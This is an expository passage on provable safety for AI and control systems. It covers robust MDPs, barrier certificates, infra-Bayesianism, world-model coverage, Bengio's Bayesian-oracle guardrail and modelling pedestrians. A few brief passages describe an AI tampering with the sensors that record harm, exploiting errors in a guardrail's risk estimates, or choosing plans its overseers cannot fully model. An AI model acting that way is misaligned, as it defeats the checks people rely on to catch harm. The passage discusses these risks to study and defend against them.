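Robust value iteration picks the worst distribution for each state separately. Researchers call the adversary that chooses these distributions "nature", and they call a model *rectangular* if nature can choose independently in each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains why this assumption makes the calculation manageable. For a fixed controller, finding the worst case becomes an ordinary Markov decision process in which nature acts by choosing distributions.

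The drawback is that the model does not preserve connections between states. Suppose a worn valve always sticks, open with probability θ or shut with probability 1 − θ. A tank bursts only if the valve sticks open while the tank fills and then sticks shut when the tank should drain. The value of θ depends on the wear and is unknown, but it stays constant and lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the two failures are independent for a given θ, the tank bursts with probability θ(1 − θ), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at θ = 0.5.

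A rectangular model allows θ to be 0.9 while the tank fills and 0.1 while it drains. This gives a bound of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, more than three times the true maximum of 0.25. If harm requires five such double failures in a row, the true maximum is 0.25⁵ (about 0.001), but the rectangular bound is 0.81⁵ (about 0.35).

The bound of 0.81 is still valid, and it would be exact if θ could change between filling and draining, for example with the temperature. Rectangularity loosens the bound only when an unknown quantity stays fixed. An engineer who knows that θ is fixed can split its range into pieces, as with starting ranges in reachability analysis, compute a bound for each piece, and take the highest. Eight pieces of width 0.1 lower the bound from 0.81 to 0.30, but the number of pieces again grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

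How freely nature may choose also affects what a controller can achieve. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) distinguishes models in which nature chooses separately for each state from those in which it chooses separately for each state and action. Interval Markov decision processes are of the second kind. Suppose one of two corridors is always closed, and a robot has to pick one every day:

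| What nature may choose | Successful days out of 100 that the robot can guarantee on average |
|---|---|
| Whether each corridor is open, separately and every day | 0 |
| Which corridor is closed, every day | 50 |
| Which corridor is closed, once and for all | 99.5 |

With separate ranges, the model drops the constraint that one corridor must be open, so in the worst case whichever one the robot picks is closed. If exactly one corridor must be closed, the robot can choose by coin toss and get through half the time. If the closed corridor never changes, the robot finds it on the first day and avoids it from then on. Grand-Clément uses a similar example to show that the best controller may need to remember the past.

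Keeping all the connections between states is usually impractical. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard in general without rectangularity, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every large case quickly. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that even finding the worst case for a fixed controller is hard.

The proof concerns n towns linked by one-way roads. A traveller starts in town A, takes a random road each day, and earns a point for each day in A, with later points worth less. Nature sets the odds of taking each road. At every town, the odds on the roads out must add up to 1, and so must the odds on the roads in. The second condition links the odds at different towns, which breaks rectangularity. It also ensures that the traveller takes at most n days on average to return to A. The total reaches its theoretical minimum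 only if every return takes exactly n days, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether such a trip exists, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

Some less general models avoid the difficulty. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies "r-rectangular" models, in which many states can share r unknown factors as long as each factor can vary independently of the others. The running time of its algorithm grows in proportion to r and to the cube of the number of states.

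### How large a model can be

By 2024, ordinary computers could handle interval models with tens of millions of transitions. In *IntervalMDP.jl*, Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) tested three programs on 35 models over a horizon of 200 steps. On the largest model, the established tool PRISM took 1,235 seconds. Their program took 372 seconds on a four-core processor and 30 seconds on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Graphics cards help because the updates for different states within a round are independent, so they can run in parallel.

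The number of transitions tends to be a bigger problem than the number of states. In the 2026 experiments of *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, the smallest model had 787 states and 520,000 transitions, and the largest had 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions. The largest model therefore had about three times as many states as the smallest, but almost 29 times as many transitions.

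Nazeri and colleagues reduce the storage by keeping separate ranges for each variable. If a system has four variables, each divided into 20 intervals, there are 20⁴ = 160,000 groups, and a standard model may need that many ranges for every group and action. Separate ranges for the four variables take only 80. The method requires the noise in each variable to be independent of the noise in the others. In experiments with ranges learned from data, it used up to 23 times less memory than a standard interval model and raised the proven probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. But the number of groups still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the largest system they tested was a robot with four variables.

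Tools that divide the state space into cells often scale poorly with the number of variables, according to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which covers a competition for tools that analyse random systems. The organisers therefore added simpler versions of some problems, reducing a vehicle model from seven variables to three and a patrol robot model from four to two.

Random simulation handles many variables better, but it gives estimates instead of bounds and can miss rare events. The same report describes two self-driving cars that change into the same lane. In one setting, ordinary simulation estimated the probability of a collision at 0, while a method designed for rare events estimated about 5 in 10 million. Both methods also assume that the model's probabilities are exactly right.

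### Certificates

A verifier can avoid listing states by finding one formula that proves the bound for all of them. Let B be a function that gives each state a number, with these properties:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every harmful state.
3. From any other state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value, for every distribution in the credal set.

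The probability of ever reaching harm from a starting state x₀ is then at most B(x₀). By the third property, the average of B over all possible runs can't rise above B(x₀) if we stop each run when it reaches harm. B is at least 1 in the runs that reach harm and never negative in the others, so if more than a fraction B(x₀) of the runs reached harm, the average would exceed B(x₀). Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a *supermartingale*, and engineers call B a *barrier certificate*. In the version without probabilities, the system can never reach a harmful state if B starts below 1 and no possible step increases it.

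Suppose a factory has 3 broken machines and must shut down if the number reaches 10. Each day the number rises by one with probability p, which may change daily but is never more than ⅓, and otherwise falls by one. The repair crew leaves for good when every machine works, which ends the process. With x broken machines, let

B(x) = 2^(x − 10)

B is 1 when 10 machines are broken. It doubles if another machine breaks and halves if the crew repairs one, so its expected value after a day is (2p + (1 − p)/2) times its current value. This factor is 1 for p = ⅓ and smaller for lower p, so the third property holds. The probability of a shutdown is therefore at most B(3) = 2⁻⁷, or about 0.0078. The exact worst-case probability is 7/1023, or about 0.0068. If the limit were a million machines instead of 10, the same algebra would still work, but value iteration would need a million states.

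If the third property fails slightly, so that B can rise by up to c per step on average, the probability of harm within N steps is at most B(x₀) + cN, and the bound weakens as N grows. Suppose the factory keeps running after all its machines are repaired, so they can break again. Then B can rise by up to 1/3072 a day on average when x = 0. The bound is about 0.13 for one year and becomes vacuous after a little more than eight years, when it reaches 1.

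Finding B is the difficult part. A common approach is to assume that B is a polynomial and have a computer look for coefficients that give it all three properties. To prove that an expression is never negative, the computer tries to write it as a sum of squares. For a polynomial of degree 4 in ten variables, this involves a matrix with 66 rows. For degree 8 in twenty variables, the matrix has 10,626 rows, and the polynomial has about 3.1 million coefficients. The search can also fail when the system is safe, because there may be no certificate of the chosen degree, and because some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares.

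B can also be a trained neural network. Training checks the properties only at sample points, so a verifier has to prove them for every state, and any counterexample it finds is added to the training data. This proof has the same difficulties as other proofs about neural networks, and it also involves an average over random outcomes.

Like other proofs, a certificate is often much easier to check than to find, so an untrusted AI could search for one. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims for proof certificates that a computer can check efficiently. One of its projects, led by Mirco Giacobbe, concerns supermartingale certificates for specifications about the order of events.

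### Infra-Bayesianism

The methods above start with a given credal set. An agent that learns from experience has to find out which description of the world is right. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well, but the usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) considers this unrealistic because an exact description of the physical world would be far too complex for an agent inside it to use. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) argues that other agents make the problem worse. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies the other might use. A strategy that does well against everything on one player's list may not be on the other player's list, so a player who adopts it becomes an opponent the other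 hasn't considered.

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020, uses hypotheses that describe the world only partly. For every action, each hypothesis gives a credal set of probability distributions over the possible results. A hypothesis is true if the real probabilities always stay within these sets. For example, a robot might have the hypothesis "the north corridor is clear with probability at least 0.9". The real probability could change every day with a staff rota too complicated for the robot to model, and the hypothesis would still be true as long as the probability never fell below 0.9.

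The agent's aim is to keep its *regret* low. Over T rounds, this is

T × (the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis) − (the agent's expected total reward)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually falls at most an arbitrarily small amount below what an agent that knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. In the long run, the robot would get through on at least about 90% of days, without ever learning the rota.

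According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), infra-Bayesian beliefs combine a probabilistic part with an offset, so they contain more than a credal set. The urn shows why this is useful. Suppose you win automatically if the marble is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so and must bet on red or blue. Before the draw, a plan to bet on blue wins with probability ⅔, while a plan to bet on red may win with probability only ⅓, so blue is the better plan.

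Now you learn that the marble isn't yellow. The usual way to update a credal set is to update each distribution in it, which gives red a probability between ⅓ and 1, and blue between 0 and ⅔. If you compare the worst cases again, you will switch to red, even though your plan already allowed for this news. The offset prevents the switch by recording what you would have expected to win from yellow under each distribution. With the chance of yellow added back, the worst case is still ⅔ for blue and ⅓ for red, so you keep to the plan.

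The theory has advanced further than its algorithms. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves limits on regret for some natural classes of hypotheses in "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and no choice changes the options available later. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to tasks with several states, where regret grows roughly with √T, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve similar regret.

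Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for bandit problems in which the options and outcomes lie in balls and each hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the chosen option to the average outcome. Their first version had regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the improvement would reduce the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

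Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. Finding the best option is then hard even if the agent already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which choosing is easy when the hypothesis is known but learning is hard.

Even an efficient algorithm with low regret wouldn't by itself make an agent safe. If each harmful round reduces the reward by one unit, a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds allows about 1,000 harmful rounds beyond those that are unavoidable under the true hypothesis. The agent can recover from these in a bandit problem, because every round starts afresh. An agent that could cause irreversible harm would need a bound on the probability of harm that also holds while it is still learning.

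## Building the model from physics, expert knowledge or data

The proofs in the last two sections assume bounds, such as that bumps change the delivery robot's speed by at most 0.1 metres a second, or that another factory machine breaks down with probability at most ⅓. If such a bound is wrong, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot or factory. An engineer can get these bounds from physics, from people who know the system or from data, and each source justifies a claim of coverage somewhat differently.

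### The scale of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if someone built them successfully. Each level implies a different kind of evidence for coverage:

| Level | World model | Evidence for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data | None that anyone can inspect |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its past predictions were accurate |
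| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Tests show that it gives enough weight to models scientists have proposed |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Experts looked for missing causes |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physics | The proof, plus measurements of the particular system |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | Coverage is automatic |

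A level 1 simulator can be accurate about everything in its data and still mislead. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that such models learn which things occur together, while a safety argument often depends on what happens when conditions change. In recordings of the heated tank under its old controller, the heater runs mostly when the water is cool. A simulator could learn to associate a running heater with cool water, and so make dangerously wrong predictions for a new controller that leaves the heater on.

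A causal model lists what influences what, so an expert can notice when an influence, such as sunlight, is missing. But experts find only the omissions they think of. Twelve years after WPA2's handshake was proved secure, an attack exploited something the proof had left out.

At level 4, physics can justify ignoring detail. A 3-kilowatt heater can't raise the average temperature of 40 litres of water by more than about 1.1 degrees a minute, because it supplies only enough energy for that. This limit holds whatever the tank's shape and however the water circulates. Someone still has to measure the heater's power and the amount of water, and rule out other sources of heat. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone isn't always enough, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from it. They also note that the specification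 must keep the system within conditions where current physics is known to be accurate.

Level 5 suits only specifications that make no claim about the world, such as "the heater is never on when the reading is 45 or more".

Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems too high, because an engineer can write "with the heater off, the water does not warm" without proving it from physics.

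### Conservative learning

If a system is too complex to model by hand, a program has to learn the model from data. An ordinary learning program picks the model that fits the data best, but that model may give wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. A conservative program keeps every model that the data haven't ruled out and treats an outcome as possible if any of those models allows it.

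Suppose the tank warms by 1.0 degrees a minute at 20 °C and by 0.8 at 40 °C, and the engineer knows that this rate changes by at most 0.02 for each degree of water temperature. The rate at 30 °C must then be between 0.8 and 1.0. At 60 °C, which is further from the data, it could be anything from 0.4 to 1.2. A straight line through the two measurements would give 0.6 at 60 °C, without showing the range of possible values.

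The range has coverage only if the limit of 0.02 is right. Data can refute such a limit but can't prove it, because the rate could jump between any two measured temperatures.

### Conformance testing

Often the engineer already has a model and uses *conformance testing* to check it against recordings of the real system. For a safety proof, the model's reachable set has to contain every recorded measurement. If it doesn't, the engineer enlarges the model until it does, usually by as little as possible, and repeats the proof.

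In one recording, the delivery robot's speed falls from 1.1 to 0.62 metres a second. Braking alone would have halved it to 0.55, so the bump was 0.07, which is within the model's limit of 0.1. In another, it falls from 0.8 to 0.27, which requires a bump of −0.13, outside that limit. The engineer must widen the range for bumps or, if the speedometer may be wrong, add a range for its error.

Recordings can't prove that a model has full coverage, although a single recording outside the model proves that it doesn't. Suppose the engineer records 999 independent bumps under the same conditions and sets the range exactly from the smallest to the largest. The next bump is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the probability that it is the smallest or largest, and therefore outside the range, is 2 in 1,000. Over the next 1,000 bumps, the chance that at least one falls outside is about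 75%.

Engineers therefore add a margin, but the recordings alone don't determine how large it should be. The recordings also cover only situations the robot was put in. If an AI later drives the robot down a ramp at twice the usual speed, they provide little evidence about the bumps there.

### Three divided by n

If n independent trials all succeed, they establish only an upper bound on the failure probability p, which is about 3/n at 95% confidence. The probability that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. A bound of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

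By this standard, we can be 95% confident only that the self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention fails at most three times per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. In a similar calculation in 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

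These figures assume that conditions stay the same. If the developers update the software, they have to restart the count unless they can show that the update makes no difference. Nobody can run 3 million trials when a trial could cause irreversible harm.

Knowledge of how the system works can reduce the number of trials needed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to calculate a system's failure rate from those of its parts. If harm requires two components to fail, 3,000 trials of each without a failure support an upper bound of one in a thousand on each component's failure rate. If the failures are independent, the bound for both failing together is one in a million.

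But 6,000 trials can't show that the failures are independent. A power cut that disables both components in 1 trial out of 10,000 would make the real risk a hundred times higher than the bound, and it would have a 74% chance of not occurring in 3,000 trials. To justify assuming independence, engineers have to look at how the components are built and powered, which again requires a causal model.

### The most cautious plausible theory

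An AI could also weigh competing theories of how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to bound the probability of harm from a single action just before an AI takes it.

Bengio and colleagues describe a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members disagree about how dangerous an action is, a majority vote gives the wrong answer whenever the right member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate is a valid upper bound on the danger, since it can't be lower than the right member's. But a committee large enough to include the right theory will probably include some absurd ones too, so Bengio and colleagues exclude theories that the data have made implausible.

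A theory's *posterior* is its probability after seeing the data. The posterior is proportional to the theory's *prior* (its probability before seeing the data) times the probability the theory gave to the data. The method ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest estimate of harm among the theories it keeps.

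For example, take four theories that each had a prior of 0.25:

| Theory | Posterior | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.05, the method drops D, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. It keeps the others, so the bound is 0.2. The posterior-weighted average of the estimates is only about 0.04. With α = 0.01, the method also keeps D, and the bound rises to 0.9.

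The probability that the bound holds at every moment is at least 1 − α/P, where P is the prior of the true theory. In the example, this minimum is 80% for α = 0.05 and 96% for α = 0.01. The proof resembles the one for barrier certificates. As long as the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior never rises. The probability that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. While the posterior stays at or above α, the method keeps the true theory, because the combined posterior can't exceed 1.

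If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule is to multiply each theory's posterior by its estimate of harm and use the estimate from the theory with the highest product, which here is D. After enough data, this estimate is never too low, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data that takes.

The main guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The true theory is on the list and has a prior above 0.
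- The list is countable, which means that someone could number the theories.
- Someone has defined harm in a way that lets every theory give it a probability.
- The AI calculates the posteriors exactly.

The first assumption, that the true theory is on the list, is the most demanding, and infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without it. If the true theory is missing, the theories that fit best may all underestimate the harm. A longer list is more likely to include it, but most theories on a long list must have small priors. If the true theory has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, as it might if it takes 100 bits to describe, a 90% guarantee needs an α of about 10⁻³¹. The method then keeps almost any theory that the data haven't decisively ruled out, however much harm it predicts.

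The method has an advantage when an AI could tamper with the evidence of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" predict the same data until the sensors first fail, and with a small enough α, the method very probably keeps both until then. If tampering also counts as harm under the first theory, the AI can avoid tampering even the first time.

#### The exploding bandit

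Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known features, each either present or absent. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold set near the best arm's average reward, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous.

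An agent could pull an arm up to 25 times per episode, and a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a limit C. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting:

- A guardrail that knew the hidden list almost eliminated explosions when C was low enough. With C = 0.1 they were common, because a 10% risk taken 25 times adds up to 93%.
- A guardrail that used the average estimate prevented all explosions at low values of C but allowed many at higher ones.
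- The cautious method with α close to 0 blocked almost every arm, so the agent rarely exploded and earned little. With α close to 1 it blocked few arms, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the average.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, each with the same prior, so a 95% guarantee requires an α of about 0.00005. If α is above 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound was too low less often than the theorem allows. But with a large α, it was usually too low for arms with a 50% chance of exploding, which matter most.

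#### The cost of a posterior

A computer can easily update 1,024 theories, but with 50 features instead of ten there would be about 10¹⁵, and theories about the real world are far more numerous. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways to approximate the posterior. One trains a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The other, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a sample of theories and adjusts their weights as data arrive. Both get closer to the exact posterior with more computation, but after a finite amount they may still have missed the true theory, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

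Finding the theories to keep is even harder than estimating the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues leave it as an open problem. Another open problem is how to stop the AI that proposes actions from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimates.

### Scientist AI

Bengio has since developed these ideas into *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that makes predictions but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm and block the action if that probability is above a threshold. It could also reject questions that assume something nearly impossible, because conditional probabilities are unreliable in those cases.

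*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the predictor itself could be dangerous. Its training data record most texts as "someone claimed X" rather than "X", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. They argue, but don't prove, that C and R are both small.

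This guarantee is relative to the posterior, which summarises what someone could reasonably expect from the data, and not to the real world, so it doesn't establish coverage. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information about the hazards, and they exclude harm caused by honest mistakes. The posterior's prediction is also an average over theories. In the example with four theories, that average would allow the action under a limit of 0.05, while the worst plausible estimate of 0.2 would block it.

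Scientist AI can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. For example, if a source is 70% likely to be careful, and its claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% likely to be true if not, the claim should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78% likely. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models already give the same answer both ways. The prompts contained evidence such as the source's past record, and each model estimated every probability in a separate conversation.

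GPT-6.1 Sol's two answers differed by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In all seven models, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so a guardrail could treat inconsistency as a warning. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Measured in log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times further from the truth than from its own calculations. The questions also listed the possible explanations, so the test doesn't show whether a model would have thought of one that wasn't listed.

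### Programs written by language models

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest having language models write world models as *probabilistic programs*. These make random choices, so each run produces one possible future. A single program defines all the probabilities, which rules out inconsistencies of the kind Potash measured. People can read the program and object to a line that leaves out sunlight. Dalrymple and colleagues place such models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them, and expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

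Games have provided the clearest results so far. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python programs that simulate ten games, using the games' written rules and records of play. A search algorithm then chose moves by running the programs. In nine of the ten games, it did at least as well as Gemini did when choosing moves directly. But a game's written rules cover everything that can happen in it, and no such rules exist for a hospital or a power grid.

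PoE-World, another system from 2025, learned models of video games such as Pong from a few observations. A language model writes many short programs that each predict one kind of effect, and the system multiplies their predictions, using weights fitted to the data. Multiplying the predictions helps accuracy but can harm coverage. If one program gives an outcome probability 0, the product is 0, whatever the other programs predict. A conservative model would instead allow an outcome if any credible program allowed it.

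Checking such programs against recordings is a form of conformance testing and has the same limits. AI makes it easier to write models and to find recordings that contradict them, but it doesn't supply evidence about events that nobody has recorded.

### Dickson's objection and Ammann's reply

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody will soon be able to model or measure real systems well enough to prove anything important about AI. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain errors, not that the rover would land safely. For the dangers that worry people most, such as Dickson's example of proving a DNA sequence harmless, a model would have to include human bodies and minds. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about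 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

Measurement is a further obstacle, because even a perfect simulation requires the body's initial state as input. In 2024, researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had checked only a small part of it for errors.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the biology required is "so wildly past the state of the art" that he has trouble describing it.

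Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, replied that Dickson asks for exact predictions when a safety proof needs only a sound overapproximation. One could show that a virus can't infect people by checking every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none lets the virus in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating the whole body.

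Her reply is right about what a proof requires, and the heated tank shows the same thing on a small scale. But the check is still very difficult. It needs a complete list of surface proteins, including rare variants, and a proof that two proteins *can't* interact, which is the kind of chemistry Hatfield-Dodds considers out of reach. It also covers only one route to harm. A DNA sequence could instead code for a toxin, or for a virus that kills crops. (Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that sound models can be precise enough to use, which is a separate objection.)

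Ammann's other example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. In tests the robot won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner but no advanced players.

The robot shows that a crude model can be good enough for a complicated physical task, but not that anyone can build a model with coverage. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on how far the springs differ from real rubber. She suggests monitoring the robot and switching to a backup controller if its behaviour departs from the model. The robot's errors also do little harm, because it loses one point when it misses a ball.

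Steve Omohundro, another coauthor, has a different answer to the DNA example. A synthesis machine can refuse every sequence that isn't on a list approved by a biosafety board, so it doesn't have to work out which sequences are harmless. The proof then concerns only the machine, which is far easier to model than a human body. The board still has to judge what is safe, and new sequences have to wait for its approval.

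### Do dangerous plans imply adequate models?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI could carry out dangerous plans reliably, adequate world models should be possible too. However, such an AI can choose a path that it is able to predict. In a town where each route passes 20 junctions with two exits each, there are about a million routes. A burglar can cross the town reliably by knowing one of them well, but a guard who has to prove that no burglar can get through needs to know them all. The burglar can also look around at each junction and change course, and so has less to predict in advance.

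A verifier that checks one proposed plan at a time has an easier task than the guard because it only has to consider the route in that plan. It still has to cover everything that could happen along that route, including effects that don't change whether the plan succeeds.

A model can be good enough for planning an attack but far too poor to support a safety guarantee, because the two also need different levels of certainty. A plan to cause a catastrophe is alarming even if it fails one time in ten. By the 3/n rule, about 30 trials without a failure support a 10% upper bound on the failure rate, while a guarantee that tolerates only one failure in a million requires about 3 million.

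Even if an adequate model exists, the verifier may not have it. It could be encoded in the AI's neural network in a form nobody can read. People would then need their own model before they could safely let the AI act. They could ask the AI to write its model down, but they would have to check that it hadn't left anything out.

The argument is stronger if the verifier can reject any plan it can't model, because the AI can then use its skill at prediction to find plans that are predictable enough to verify. The model only has to cover the plans that the verifier allows.

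## Modelling people and opponents

Many plans a verifier checks depend on what people will do. A delivery robot shares the pavement with pedestrians, and a clinic's schedule depends on whether patients turn up. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and readable, and they note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism to keep the model readable. The model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the proof has to cover all of them. Some behaviours can be random, such as "misses each appointment with probability 0.2".

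The assumption that a pedestrian moves at up to 2.5 metres a second is short, and anyone who thinks people move faster can object to it. It covers drunk, distracted and deliberately obstructive pedestrians, as well as people who change their habits because of the AI. For example, a proof that already allows for drivers pushing in front of self-driving cars still holds if they start to do it more often.

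A reachable set encloses all the possible behaviours at once, so the verifier doesn't have to go through them one at a time. A person who picks one of five moves every half second has 15,625 possible sequences over three seconds, and three such people have about 3.8 trillion combinations between them. The main drawback is a loss of precision, because the set must include many actions that people can take but almost never do.

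### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian standing at the kerb. The car needs about 3 seconds to stop, including reaction time, so it has to plan at least that far ahead. If the pedestrian may move at up to 2.5 metres a second in any direction, they could be anywhere within a circle reaching 7.5 metres from where they are now. Two traffic lanes of 3.5 metres each are 7 metres wide, so the circle reaches across both, and a car that must stay out of it can't pass.

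Limiting the pedestrian's acceleration helps only a little. If the pedestrian starts from a standstill and can't accelerate faster than 2 metres per second squared, the circle shrinks to about 12 metres across, which still blocks the road. The assumed top speed of 2.5 metres a second is a slow jog, which is too low for a cautious limit because it leaves out a child running after a ball. For a sprinter who can reach 10 metres a second almost at once, the circle would be nearly 60 metres across.

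The car can do better if it keeps watching the pedestrian and brakes when they move. The specification must then change, because a pedestrian can always walk into a parked car. Suppose it forbids contact only while the car is moving. If the pedestrian is 1.5 metres from the car's path, they need at least 0.6 seconds to reach it. A car that reacts instantly and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that time from 3.6 metres per second, or 13 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second, the limit falls to about 2 km/h. The car can now get past, but too slowly to be acceptable on a street full of people.

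### Narrowing the set

To drive at normal speeds, a planner has to rule out some of what people could physically do. Each way of doing this adds an assumption to the safety proof.

The simplest assumption is that people follow traffic rules. If the model assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement except at crossings, it can remove the part of a pedestrian's circle of reachable positions that lies in the road, and the car can pass at 50 km/h. The proof then doesn't cover anyone who steps out. The planner can drop the assumption as soon as it sees a person break the rule, but by then the car may be too close to stop.

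Similar assumptions about drivers are common. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that Mobileye published in 2017, assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than a fixed limit. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the rear car reacts in half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would have to stay 65 metres back. If the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², 26 metres is enough. The assumption fails if the front car hits a stationary lorry, because the crash slows it faster than the limit.

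Learned predictions can shrink the set much further. Suppose an engineer measures how far each of 999 recorded pedestrians ended up from where a trained model predicted. If the 950th smallest error is 1.5 metres, the next pedestrian will be within 1.5 metres of the prediction with probability at least 95%, by the same ranking argument as for the recorded bumps. The circle is now 3 metres across instead of 15. But the argument assumes that the next pedestrian is like the recorded ones, which may be false if people behave differently around a car without a driver. Even if the assumption is true, a car that passes 100 independent pedestrians has up to a 99.4% chance of meeting at least one who leaves the circle. The proof doesn't cover pedestrians who leave the circle, though most of them will not step in front of the car.

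For large groups, an engineer can sometimes predict the total without predicting what any one person will do. If each of 10,000 households boils a kettle at a given moment with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the number of kettles is almost always between 850 and 1,150. A purely nondeterministic model would have to allow anything from 0 to 10,000. The narrower range depends on the assumption of independence, which fails at half-time in a televised football match, when many viewers put the kettle on at once.

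### The freezing robot

Planners can also assume that people will help to avoid a collision, an idea from research on robots in crowds. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described a failure they called the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

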